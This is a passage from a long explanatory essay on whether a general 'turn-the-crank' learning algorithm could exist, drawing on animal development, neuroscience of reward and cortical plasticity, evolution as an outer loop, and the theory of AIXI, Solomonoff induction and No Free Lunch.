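The robots show that walking soon after birth does not prove that a gait is innate. A foal with suitable reflexes, limited joint movement and a strong urge to stand might learn much of its walk in its first half-hour. But those aids would be innate, and there is more direct evidence for inherited walking circuits. Physiologists found over a century ago that a cat's spinal cord can produce the alternating rhythm of steps without signals from the brain. The foal also does much more than the robots did.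 It runs, and it sees its mother, recognises her as something to follow and steers after her, while both robots learned to walk without cameras. Karpathy is therefore probably right about the foal, though its speed is not the best evidence.

Human babies fit his view less well. Dupoux and colleagues describe how babies roll and crawl before they stand, learn to walk through trial and error, and don't begin by imitating how adults move. Even with a year to practise, babies benefit from a body that makes the problem easier, because their muscles tend to work in groups, which leaves fewer movements to try.

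### Is evolution the algorithm?

If much of an animal's ability comes from evolution, then evolution and lifetime learning together could be considered the turn-the-crank algorithm. Zador describes them as two nested loops, the same arrangement as in DiscoRL. Natural selection is the outer loop, with the number of offspring as its reward.

This process as a whole meets Karpathy's demands surprisingly well. Variation, inheritance and selection form a single, simple procedure. Nobody prepared the data, adjusted the settings or restarted a failed run. The process has produced animals as capable as squirrels, which no program has done. Whether it learns "from experience alone" depends on whose experience counts. A foal's own experience does not enter its genes, and the outer loop passes on only the record of which genomes survived.

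Repeating evolution's search would take an enormous amount of time or computation. Zador describes evolution as acting on "countless quadrillions" of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Testing only one quadrillion robots for an hour each, the length of Wu and colleagues' training run, would take about 114 billion years if they were tested one at a time, roughly eight times the age of the universe. Testing a million at once would still take 114,000 years. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2012 that simulating the nervous systems in evolution's history within one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Even the lower figure would require ten trillion supercomputers that each perform 10¹⁸ operations per second.

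The resources needed could be greater still. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, however unlikely that was. If most planets like ours never get beyond microbes, Earth's history was a lucky run, and an engineer would have to plan for many unlucky ones.

There are also reasons to expect a route that needs less computation than evolution did. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and most of its trials went to other things, such as resisting parasites. Turing's experimenter can also work out why a design failed, which evolution cannot do. Shuvaev and colleagues avoided blind search by using gradients, which give the direction in which to change each number. Dupoux and colleagues propose another two-level system, in which an outer loop inspired by evolution finds the initial states of several learning components and of a controller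 that switches between them. They say human experts currently do that work, so learning is "outsourced" to them. Karpathy's shortcut is pretraining on human text.

The small size of the genome gives some further hope. A squirrel's DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, and with an egg cell and a mother, that is enough to grow an animal that learns to live in a forest. So a capable learner can develop from a compact starting point. But the number of possible 750-megabyte sequences is still enormous to search, and nobody knows how much of that DNA encodes a general learning mechanism and how much is specific to squirrels.

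### What evolution and engineers supplied

| Input | Newborn foal | Robot of Smith and colleagues | Robot of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The womb, then the savannah with its mother nearby; no second try after a fatal mistake | Five real surfaces; people kept the robot inside the area, and a ready-made program stood it up after falls | A real training area; people moved the robot at the edges |
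| Reward | Hunger, fear and the urge to stay near its mother, all shaped by evolution | Forward speed, with a penalty for turning | Five stages from lying down to walking |
| Built-in structure and knowledge | A body suited to running, spinal circuits for stepping, senses and rules for learning | Limited joint movement, a starting crouch, motor control and the learning algorithm | Motor control, a filter on commands, and the design of the world model, actor and critic |
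| Prepared data | None from people; activity before birth, such as retinal waves in other mammals, may play a similar role | No demonstrations | No demonstrations |
| Tuning or intervention | Natural selection over many generations | Settings chosen in simulation; crouch and reward changed after early trials | One group of settings for four different robots, based on earlier versions of Dreamer |

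## Animal learning after birth: one general rule or several

A foal may need little learning to run for the first time, but a young squirrel spends months learning which branches hold its weight and where to find food. Sutton thinks this later learning follows a few simple principles. If he is right, somebody might write those principles as a program, and animals would still be good evidence for a turn-the-crank algorithm, even though evolution gave them a head start.

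### Sutton's squirrel

"Squirrels don't go to school," Sutton told Patel, yet they learn all about the world. He argues that animals don't receive the examples of correct outputs that a learner copies in supervised learning. For a squirrel jumping to a branch, the correct output would be a set of muscle commands, and no squirrel is ever given one. It can only observe that one event follows another, or that it did something and landed badly. It learns to predict from the first and learns by trial and error from the second.

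Some of the oldest experiments in animal psychology support him. In 1898, Edward Thorndike described shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened when a cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats scratched and bit at everything until they happened to get out, and over many trials they escaped faster. Thorndike also tried to teach cats by letting untrained ones watch a cat that knew the way out and by moving some cats' paws through the right action, but neither method helped. Later researchers did find that some cats learned faster after watching another cat.

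Squirrels learn from each other too. In 2010, Hopewell, Leaver and colleagues let grey squirrels watch another squirrel take a nut from one of two pots. The observers learned faster when the remaining food was in the other pot than in the same one. They used what they saw as information about where to find food rather than copying the other squirrel's choice, which fits Sutton's account.

Patel objected that children imitate from an early age. Sutton replied that babies wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to follow. Early babbling supports him, because it does not resemble the language around the baby, and children with hearing loss babble too, as Dupoux and colleagues point out. Sutton granted that a child may want to make the same sound as its mother, but nobody can show the child which muscles to tighten.

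Sutton also thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface". Patel found this odd, since no squirrel has gone to the moon. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist, partly supports Sutton in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone*. He thinks that a mouse's cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, has a lot in common with a person's, and that evolution may have needed only a few genetic changes to make more of it.

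### Several kinds of learning

Sutton's two principles don't work in the same way for every kind of event. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water, with a light and a click whenever a rat drank. Some rats received electric shocks and others became ill. Afterwards, the shocked rats avoided water that came with the light and click but not water with the flavour, while the rats that had been ill did the opposite. Both groups had experienced the same signals, so a general rule for linking events that occur together cannot explain the difference. Rats apparently start out assuming that food causes sickness, which is useful for an animal that eats whatever it finds.

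Sutton also told Patel it was "absolutely obvious" that supervised learning does not happen in animals. That is too strong if one part of an animal can supply the training target for another. Eric Knudsen fitted young barn owls with prism glasses that shifted everything they saw to one side. Over several weeks, the owls' brains adjusted the map they use to locate sounds until it matched what the owls saw. Sutton's main point still holds because no outside teacher took part, but the owls did learn from a target, which their vision supplied.

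In 1999, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that different parts of the brain specialise in different kinds of learning. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, learns from errors like the owls'. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep inside the brain, learn from reward. The cortex finds patterns in its input without needing errors or reward. A program with three learning rules would not have a single general rule, but it could still be fairly clean. DreamerV3 also trains its world model, critic and actor in different ways.

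### Is the cortex one general learner?

The cortex does more varied work than either of the other two parts. It takes part in vision, hearing, planning and language, although its tissue looks much the same everywhere. In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every area of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that areas differ mainly in what they are connected to. A single rule could then produce many abilities from different inputs. Marblestone suggests one possible rule, in which each area learns to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as what an animal is about to see from what it hears. He adds that nobody knows whether this is right.

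In Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT, surgeons operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the eyes grew into the relay station that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex. Jitendra Sharma and colleagues reported in 2000 that many cells in this rewired cortex responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in visual cortex do. Neighbouring cells tended to prefer similar angles, though the arrangement was less orderly than in normal visual cortex.

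Laurie von Melchner and colleagues tested whether rewired ferrets could see with their auditory cortex. They rewired only one half of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. During training, the lights appeared only where the ferrets could see them with the normal half of the brain. When the researchers later showed a light to the rewired half, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. After the researchers destroyed the auditory cortex on that side, the ferrets no longer treated those lights as lights. With the rewired half, the ferrets saw fine detail less well than with a normal visual system.

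Karpathy mentions experiments of this kind in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*. He compares the transformer, the type of network behind language models, to a piece of cortex because the same design can learn from text, sound or video. The ferret experiments partly support this comparison. Light on the retina and sound produce neural activity with different structures, and the structure of the retinal activity apparently helped to organise the tissue that received it.

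People can also find a new way to do something after losing the usual one. In 1971, an illness destroyed the nerves that let Ian Waterman, aged 19, feel where his limbs were. His muscles still worked, but at first he could not sit up. Over more than a year, he taught himself to walk by watching his body and planning each movement. No doctor could tell him which commands to send to his muscles, so he found them by trial and error. Walking never became automatic again, and he fell if the lights went out.

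### The case against a flexible cortex

Recoveries like Waterman's do not require any part of the cortex to take on a new function. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, re-examined classic studies of animals and patients and concluded that such changes do not happen. They argue that areas other researchers describe as acquiring a new function are making more use of abilities they already had.

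Part of their argument concerns how researchers draw maps of the cortex. Suppose a patch of cortex responds with a strength of 10 to touch on the hand and 3 to touch on the face. A map that shows only the strongest response labels it "hand". After the hand is amputated, the response to it drops to 0 and the label changes to "face", but the face has not taken over the patch, because the response to the face is still 3.

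Research on amputation partly supports this. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* describes monkeys that had lost sensation from an arm. The hand area of their brains came to respond to touch on the lower face, probably because signals took a new route below the cortex. Early studies of human amputees reported something similar, but later ones challenged it. In 2025, Hunter Schone, Tamar Makin and colleagues published scans of three people before and after an arm amputation. When these people tried to move their missing fingers, their brain activity was still much like it had been before the operation, for up to five years in one case. But in people born without a hand, other body parts activate much of the area that would have served it.

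*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes three conditions that Makin and Krakauer set for real reorganisation. A brain area must receive a new input, perform a computation it does not normally perform, and pass on the result to support a new behaviour. The changes seen in blindness do not clearly meet these conditions. In blind people, the visual cortex responds to sound and touch, but it may have received weak signals of this kind all along. Some areas also keep their usual speciality. For example, an area that responds to written words in sighted readers responds to Braille in blind readers.

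The ferrets are harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain, because the surgeons did give the auditory cortex a new input, and the animals used it to see. A defender of their view could answer that auditory cortex already compares neighbouring frequencies, and that comparing neighbouring points of light is a similar calculation. This would explain why the ferrets could see, and why they saw less well than normal, but not why cells in their auditory cortex came to be arranged so much like those in visual cortex.

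This dispute is about whether an area can change what it computes. Different areas could still use the same learning rule while their inherited connections limit what each can learn. An engineer copying the cortex might then need only one rule, but would also have to copy a great deal of wiring; one widely used map divides the human cortex into 180 areas on each side.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

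The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks some parts of the brain depend more on learning than others. In his essay *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out useless and becomes useful only through learning. This "learning subsystem" includes the cortex and striatum (part of the basal ganglia), which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about another 10%. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. He calls it the "steering subsystem" because it supplies reflexes and rewards that guide the learning subsystem.

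A system can learn from scratch without being a blank slate. For example, a neural network whose connections start out random learns from scratch even if its designer chose its layout carefully. Byrnes says that a cortex with 50,000 completely different learning rules would still fit his definition, although he doesn't expect to find one. His hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that the brain has a single simple algorithm. That conclusion also requires Mountcastle's claim that the cortex is uniform, which Byrnes accepts with some allowance for differences in wiring and settings.

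One of his arguments concerns the 50 billion granule cells of the cerebellum. Each combines a few incoming signals, and the genome is too small to specify every combination. The fine detail of the wiring is therefore probably random, as it seems to be in similar cells in genetically identical fruit flies. If so, whatever receives signals from these cells has to learn what they are useful for.

Byrnes also argues that the brainstem could account for the useful behaviour of newborns. A mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The argument also fits evidence that cats whose cortex was removed soon after birth still grew up able to walk, eat and groom themselves. On this view, the zebra foal could run soon after birth with most of its cortex still untrained.

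The evidence about human newborns is less clear. Babies may have learned something before researchers test them, which makes it difficult to prove that any ability is innate, but also difficult to test Byrnes's hypothesis. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think the cortex contains evolved, specialised modules, and Byrnes acknowledges that they would disagree with him. He says he is confident mostly because he has been able to explain many facts with the hypothesis. That is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because someone who looks hard enough for an explanation can often find one.

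### The reward function that evolution wrote

If Byrnes is right, the learning part might be fairly simple, but it would depend on an elaborate set of rewards. Evolution could not just reward survival and reproduction, because an animal has to learn what is dangerous before it gets killed.

Marblestone develops this point in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*. Food and warmth are rewarding, but so are play and exploration, which teach an animal skills it will need later. A beaver may find picking up sticks rewarding, and a young squirrel pays attention to acorns. Squirrels and people have similar learning machinery, but different rewards lead squirrels to bury nuts and people to learn to deceive each other. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have neglected such rewards because they prefer mathematically simple training goals. He also suspects that the brain evolved to switch on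 different training signals at different stages of growth, which gives it something like a curriculum.

These rewards have to apply to things that evolution could not specify in advance. Marblestone gives the example of fearing a spider. The brainstem has its own simple visual system, which triggers a flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards a person. Elsewhere in the brain, a group of cells learns to predict the flinch from whatever else is going on. If a person flinches several times when a spider appears, the cells that respond to the idea of a spider help predict the flinch, so their connections grow stronger. Later, when someone says "there's a spider on your back", the prediction alone is enough to cause alarm, without the brainstem having to process the sentence. Byrnes calls these predicting cells Thought Assessors and thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of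 kinds.

Marblestone calls this theory very speculative, but he cites some evidence for it. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. For a neuron to connect to one particular other neuron without any learning, the two need distinctive molecules to recognise each other, which makes them distinct cell types. A region that only has to learn can repeat a few types many times. But these deep regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could account for much of the variety.

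The theory would also help explain how a small genome produces a capable learner. Patel suggested that a reward might take one line of computer code. A thousand lines of 100 characters each would fill 100 kilobytes, about one part in 7,500 of the genome's 750 megabytes.

These rewards matter more for Karpathy's question than the exact number of learning rules. A reward for playing, exploring or picking up sticks already contains part of the solution, like the tenth of a point that the corridor robot could get for each roll towards the charger. A machine would not need a squirrel's rewards, but nobody knows how few rewards a general learner would need.

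### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

Researchers know more about how the brain uses rewards than about how it produces them. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical that many brain areas use in learning. At first, the neurons fired when a monkey received a drop of juice. After the monkey learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal level at the moment the juice was due.

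In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matches the temporal-difference error, R + γV(S′) − V(S), which Sutton had introduced for machines. Suppose that the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting:

| Event | Old prediction V(S) | Reward R | New prediction V(S′) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before any learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Signal appears after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
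| Juice arrives as predicted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A neuron that simply reported reward would fire in the third case, but these neurons did not.

The dopamine signal also appears to cause learning. Rats that know a sound predicts sugar learn little about a light that later comes on with the sound, since the sugar no longer surprises them. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived, and the rats then did learn about the light, as expected if dopamine carries the error that drives learning.

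In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged this account, proposing that the brain starts from an important event and looks back for its cause. Suppose a bell rings 100 times and juice follows 10 of those rings, but juice never comes without the bell. A learner looking forwards from the bell would find juice only 10% of the time, but one looking back from the juice would find that the bell came first every time, which makes it a likely cause. A learner that looks back also does less work, because it updates mainly when something important happens.

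In an experiment comparing the theories, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. The mice could not learn to predict the drops, so the prediction error in standard temporal-difference learning should not have grown with experience. Their dopamine response did grow, as the new theory predicted.

Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues defended temporal-difference learning in 2025. They taught mice that a smell predicted a reward, then added extra rewards between the trials. The mice's dopamine response to the first smell fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a second smell came before them. The model of Jeong and colleagues did not explain this difference, but a temporal-difference learner did, as long as it treated the time between trials as a situation with its own value.

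That condition is also a weakness, because researchers who may choose how an animal divides its experience into situations can make temporal-difference learning fit many different results. Another problem is that mice seem to learn more from each trial when rewards are further apart. In a 2023 preprint, Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues reported that mice learned just as much over the same total time when up to 19 of every 20 pairings of a signal and a reward were removed. Under a rule with a fixed step size α, mice would learn much less from so few trials.

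Dopamine neurons therefore do roughly, though perhaps not exactly, what Sutton's rule describes. The match is impressive because he developed the rule before anyone knew of these recordings. But the rule covers the part of animal learning that engineers can already write in one line. They still lack the brain's rewards and its way of dividing experience into useful situations.

### How much do animals learn from reward?

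Karpathy doubts that reward explains much of animal intelligence. He told Patel that animals use reinforcement learning mostly for motor tasks, such as learning to throw, and that people hardly use it to solve problems. He said that a person who solves a problem reviews which steps were useful, while the method used to train language models credits every step of a successful attempt.

A 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik partly supports him. They let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it, then put food at the end on the eleventh day. By the next day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start. They must have learned the layout of the maze before they had any reward for it.

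This result is consistent with Sutton's account, which has always included a learned world model. It suggests that he and Karpathy disagree partly about what counts as reinforcement learning. Karpathy uses the term for adjusting actions according to their results, while Sutton uses it for a complete agent that also learns to predict what will happen.

Karpathy's narrower claim may still be wrong. Marblestone says the basal ganglia appear to use simple reinforcement learning to choose among a fairly small set of actions. He says some of these actions may be mental, such as retrieving a memory or letting one area of the cortex communicate with another. If so, a person could learn from reward how to think about a problem as well as how to throw a ball. Researchers have not settled how much of human reasoning develops this way.

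### Songs, seals and other people

Young songbirds can learn to copy an adult's song without being given the right commands for their vocal muscles. A young male zebra finch listens to an adult and memorises the adult's song as a target. He then practises thousands of times, and his own song slowly comes to resemble the one he remembers.

In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues found a reward signal that could drive this practice. They sometimes played noise over one part of a zebra finch's song, so that the bird seemed to have made a mistake. Its dopamine neurons fired less after the noise, and more when the bird expected noise but heard none. Asterisk adds that these error signals are much weaker when a male sings to a possible mate, as if he had stopped practicing. Evolution has thus given the bird a way to make a new reward out of something it hears.

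The finch's goal is not entirely learned. Males that grow up without hearing a song produce an abnormal one. In 2009, Olga Fehér and colleagues let young finches learn from such a male, then let another generation learn from those pupils, and so on. Within three or four generations, the song was much like that of wild finches. Each generation copied its teacher with small changes, and an inherited preference pushed those changes toward the wild song.

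Children are selective about what they copy. In 2002, György Gergely and colleagues showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the children later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, and the others used their hands. The researchers concluded that children copy an odd action when it seems to have a purpose. This selective copying also looks more like learning from evidence than like supervised learning.

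The harder problem for Sutton is how much people learn from each other. Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument about hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to find the seal, prepare the bait, and process the meat so that nobody gets poisoned. No individual could work out all these steps in one lifetime. People learn them by imitating their elders and sometimes make small improvements, which the next generation inherits. Culture is then another outer loop, which runs faster than evolution but still takes much longer than a single life.

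Sutton said he agreed with this account, but he considered imitation "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. He may be right that the extra machinery is small. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes. The children did about twice as well on social problems, which included learning a solution by watching someone. But even a small addition can greatly increase what a child eventually knows, because the child can then learn from thousands of years of other people's experience.

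Henrich's argument counts against the idea that a single human-like learner, alone with its own experience, would soon rediscover seal hunting or semiconductors, but not against the possibility of a machine that learns as well as a squirrel. Sutton answers that every child has to start again, but an engineer can copy a trained machine and let the copy continue from there. He thinks such copying would be much more important than learning from people. The first machine would still have to discover for itself whatever people did not teach it.

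Sutton told Sequoia Capital that there is no reason in principle why prior knowledge should conflict with learning, and that nature and nurture "should be friends". Animal studies support him on this, because even a squirrel's simplest learning depends on an inherited reward system.

### What evolution and other animals supplied

| Input | Young squirrel | Young zebra finch | Child of seal hunters |
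|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A forest, with its mother's care at first | A nest within hearing of an adult singer | The Arctic, with a family that provides food and shelter |
| Reward | Food, safety and play, through circuits that evolution shaped | A match with the remembered song, which matters less during courtship | Food and warmth, and probably also approval |
| Built-in structure and knowledge | Senses, reflexes, learning rules and inherited wiring | The same kinds of structure, and a preference for certain songs | The same kinds of structure, and an inclination to learn from others |
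| Prepared data | None, though other squirrels reveal where food is | The adult's song | Techniques that earlier generations worked out |
| Tuning or intervention | Natural selection beforehand, and changes in learning as the brain grows | Natural selection, and a limited period early in life for learning the song | Natural selection, and adults who choose tasks and correct mistakes |

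## AIXI: a mathematical definition of a general learner

A learner with unlimited computing power could start with much less than a squirrel, which inherits its rewards and much of its wiring, or DreamerV3, which relies on fixes its designers collected over three versions of the algorithm. Marcus Hutter's 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defined such a learner, now called AIXI. It acts in one world for one lifetime and receives observations and rewards. It assumes only that a computer program could simulate that world.

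AIXI is a formula that nobody can run. The first section described a program that tries every robot controller up to 1,000 bits long, each in its own copy of the world. AIXI doesn't need these copies, because it compares possible worlds by calculation and acts only in the real one.

### Weighting programs by their length

Hutter built on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose a learner has seen 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next number. Many programs print a sequence that starts this way. One repeats "01" forever, and a slightly longer one prints "01" three times and then only ones. Solomonoff's method uses all of them but gives shorter ones more weight. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore gets 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. After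 each new number, the method drops every program that printed something else. It then predicts the next number by adding up the weights of the remaining programs that print each possibility.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the method needs a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains the method's main guarantee using log loss. A predictor that gave a probability of p to the number that came next pays −log₂ p bits, so a coin toss costs 1 bit each time. If a program of length ℓ prints the true sequence x, then

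ξ(x) ≥ 2^−ℓ, and therefore −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ ℓ

where ξ(x) is the probability that the weighted vote gave to the whole sequence. The first inequality holds because ξ(x) is a sum of weights, and the true program's weight is one of them. If a 100-bit program prints the sequence, the learner pays at most 100 bits in total, even for a trillion numbers.

### From prediction to action

In AIXI, each program is a possible world. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a formula for the action at step t, which amounts to

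aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₙ) Σ(oₙrₙ) [rₜ + … + rₙ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₙ) = o₁r₁…oₙrₙ) 2^−ℓ(q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is the reference machine, q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length. The last sum covers every program that prints the observations o and rewards r when it receives the actions a. Everything before step t has already happened, so this condition excludes programs that don't reproduce the past observations and rewards. The square brackets contain the total reward from step t to step n, the furthest step the agent considers. Further left, each Σ sums over the possible observations and rewards, and each max picks the agent's best action. The "arg max" returns the first action of the best plan.

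Suppose an agent has two buttons and four presses, and only three programs could be its world:

| Program | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1 | 2 |

Before the first press, A has a probability of 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7. If the agent plays as well as it can after the first press, it earns about 1.86 points on average by starting with left and about 1.43 by starting with right. It therefore presses left, which earns more because the agent finds out whether A is true without risking a point.

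Say it receives 1 point. Program A predicted 0 and drops out, which leaves B with a probability of 2/3 and C with 1/3. Pressing left three more times would earn 3 points. If the agent tries right and B is true, it gets nothing for that press and goes back to left for 2 points. If C is true, it gets 2 points on each press, or 6 in total. The average is

2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 6 ≈ 3.33

so the agent presses right, although B is more likely. If it had only one press left, right would earn 2/3 of a point on average and left would earn 1, so it would press left.

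Unlike DreamerV3, AIXI needs no bonus to make it vary its actions, because its formula already counts what the agent could gain later from something it learns now.

### What the theory proves

AIXI's predictions improve quickly. Veness and colleagues show that the squared errors in its predicted probabilities add up to at most K ln 2 on average, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true world. If K is 1,000, the average total is at most about 693. This means that, on average, no more than about 69,300 steps can have a squared error of 0.01 or more, however long the agent runs.

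This guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes. For example, AIXI may never learn what is behind a door it never opens.

AIXI is also the best agent on average, in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable worlds when each world is counted according to its weight (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score. AIXI's optimality follows almost directly from its definition, since the formula picks the action with the best weighted average. This result doesn't show how well AIXI does in any particular world.

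No agent can do well in every computable world. Suppose an agent must choose once between two doors. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, and in another world the rewards are swapped. Whichever door the agent opens, it gets 0 forever in one of the two worlds. But if the agent can see its whole situation and recover from every mistake in all the candidate worlds, it ends up acting optimally as it looks further and further ahead. AlphaZero had both advantages, since it saw the whole board and could start a new game after every loss.

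Researchers had also conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in whatever situation it was in, even after mistakes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this is false, because unsuitable weights can keep AIXI from ever doing so.

### Why nobody can run it

To calculate the weighted vote exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs print the observations so far. Some programs run for a billion steps before they print the next number, and others run forever without printing it. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can distinguish the two kinds.

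A cleverer method of prediction wouldn't solve the problem. Sterkenburg gives a short version of a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts sequences of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence that defeats it by always choosing the number to which the program gives the lower probability. If it gives 1 a probability of 70%, the next number is 0. The predictor never learns this sequence, even though another program can print it by running the predictor and doing the opposite.

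So no program can learn every computable pattern. A turn-the-crank algorithm could still learn the patterns of our world, as long as nothing arranges events to defeat it. An opponent can do that, as when adversaries beat the Go program KataGo by running a copy of its network to predict its replies.

A computer could approximate AIXI's choice ever more closely and would eventually settle on the right action, but nobody could tell when it had done so. Sterkenburg points out that any computable rule for when to stop turns the approximation into an ordinary program, so Putnam's argument applies again.

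*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) also describes AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs at most l bits long that take at most t computing steps per action. Unlike the programs in AIXI, which are candidate worlds, these are candidate agents, and each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate among those proven not to be too high. Hutter argues that it is superior to any other agent within the same limits.

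AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, needs computing time on the order of t · 2^l for each action, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the number of steps each program may run. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 candidate programs. If each may run for 1,000 steps, a supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need 40 million years to choose one action, and each additional bit would double that time.

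### An approximation that learned small games

Veness and colleagues, including David Silver, built a practical approximation of AIXI by restricting both halves of the formula. Their agent considers only worlds in which the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits, and it gives simpler ones more weight. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero later did.

The agent was given eight small problems and a version of *Pac-Man*, and it started each one without knowing the rules. On the small problems it came close to the best possible performance, and it matched or beat two other general learning programs. It needed 500,000 steps of experience to play noughts and crosses well against an opponent that moved at random, and five million for a poker game with three cards. In another problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. The agent can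 listen for the tiger in exchange for a small penalty, but it hears the correct location only 85% of the time. It played almost perfectly after 25,000 steps, when it searched for over 10 seconds before each action.

*Pac-Man* was much harder because the agent could see only nearby walls and whatever lay in a straight line from it. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them edible.

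These results show that AIXI can guide the design of a working program, but the approximation lost much of what makes the formula attractive. It did not plan far enough ahead to account for the benefits of exploration, so Veness and colleagues made it act at random much of the time early in training. They also chose separately for each game the length of its memory, how far it looked ahead and how much it explored. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

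### No Free Lunch

Another objection to the theory would hold even with unlimited computing. Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem, which Marcus used against the blank slate, implies that no learner beats chance on average over all conceivable worlds. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose an unknown function turns each number from 0 to 18 into a number from the same range, and we observe that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. A learner that considers all functions equally likely therefore has no reason to favor 0 as the answer, though most people would guess it.

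The learner can't get better assumptions from earlier problems either, because the same counting applies to the whole series of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the point to evolution. Suppose a population has an equal share of creatures for every possible function, and a creature dies if it answers the day's question wrongly. Every creature alive after three days has been right three times, but only one in nineteen of them survives the fourth day, the rate expected by chance. Evolution on Earth started from a more favorable mix, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

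As the first section noted, the theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable worlds, while a general learner only has to succeed in ours. Almost all conceivable worlds lack any pattern. For example, fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of 1,000 bits can come from a program more than 10 bits shorter than the sequence.

A learner can favor patterned sequences while predicting others only slightly worse. Suppose a predictor gives half its weight to "all zeros" and half to coin tosses. Its total log loss on 1,000 zeros in a row is about 1 bit, compared with 1,000 bits for coin tosses alone. On any other sequence of that length, its loss is 1,001 bits. The No Free Lunch theorem still holds, because the predictor does much better on one sequence and slightly worse on about 10^301 others. But in a world with patterns, the large gain is well worth the small loss, so the theorem doesn't rule out a general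 learner there.

It is less clear why the learner should expect patterns that short programs produce. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for simplicity explains the success of Solomonoff's method. The method eventually learns every computable pattern because it gives every program some weight, and other weightings would do that too. The weights do affect how much prediction error the learner accumulates before it finds the pattern, but that doesn't settle which programs should get the larger weights.

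Ebtekar and colleagues answer that a learner should favour programs that are easy to reach with the information it already has. A person who owns a copy of *Hamlet* needs only the title to find the text, while someone without a copy needs the whole text. They put everything the learner has access to, such as software, data and the Web, on an extra tape that its programs can read. Their main theorem is

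L(M, x) − L(p, x) ≤ MI(p : x) + c

where L is the total log loss on the data x, M is Solomonoff's method with access to the tape, p is any rival predictor and c is a constant. MI(p : x) is the information about x that the rival contains and the tape lacks. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if it already contains some of the answers, such as next year's sports results.

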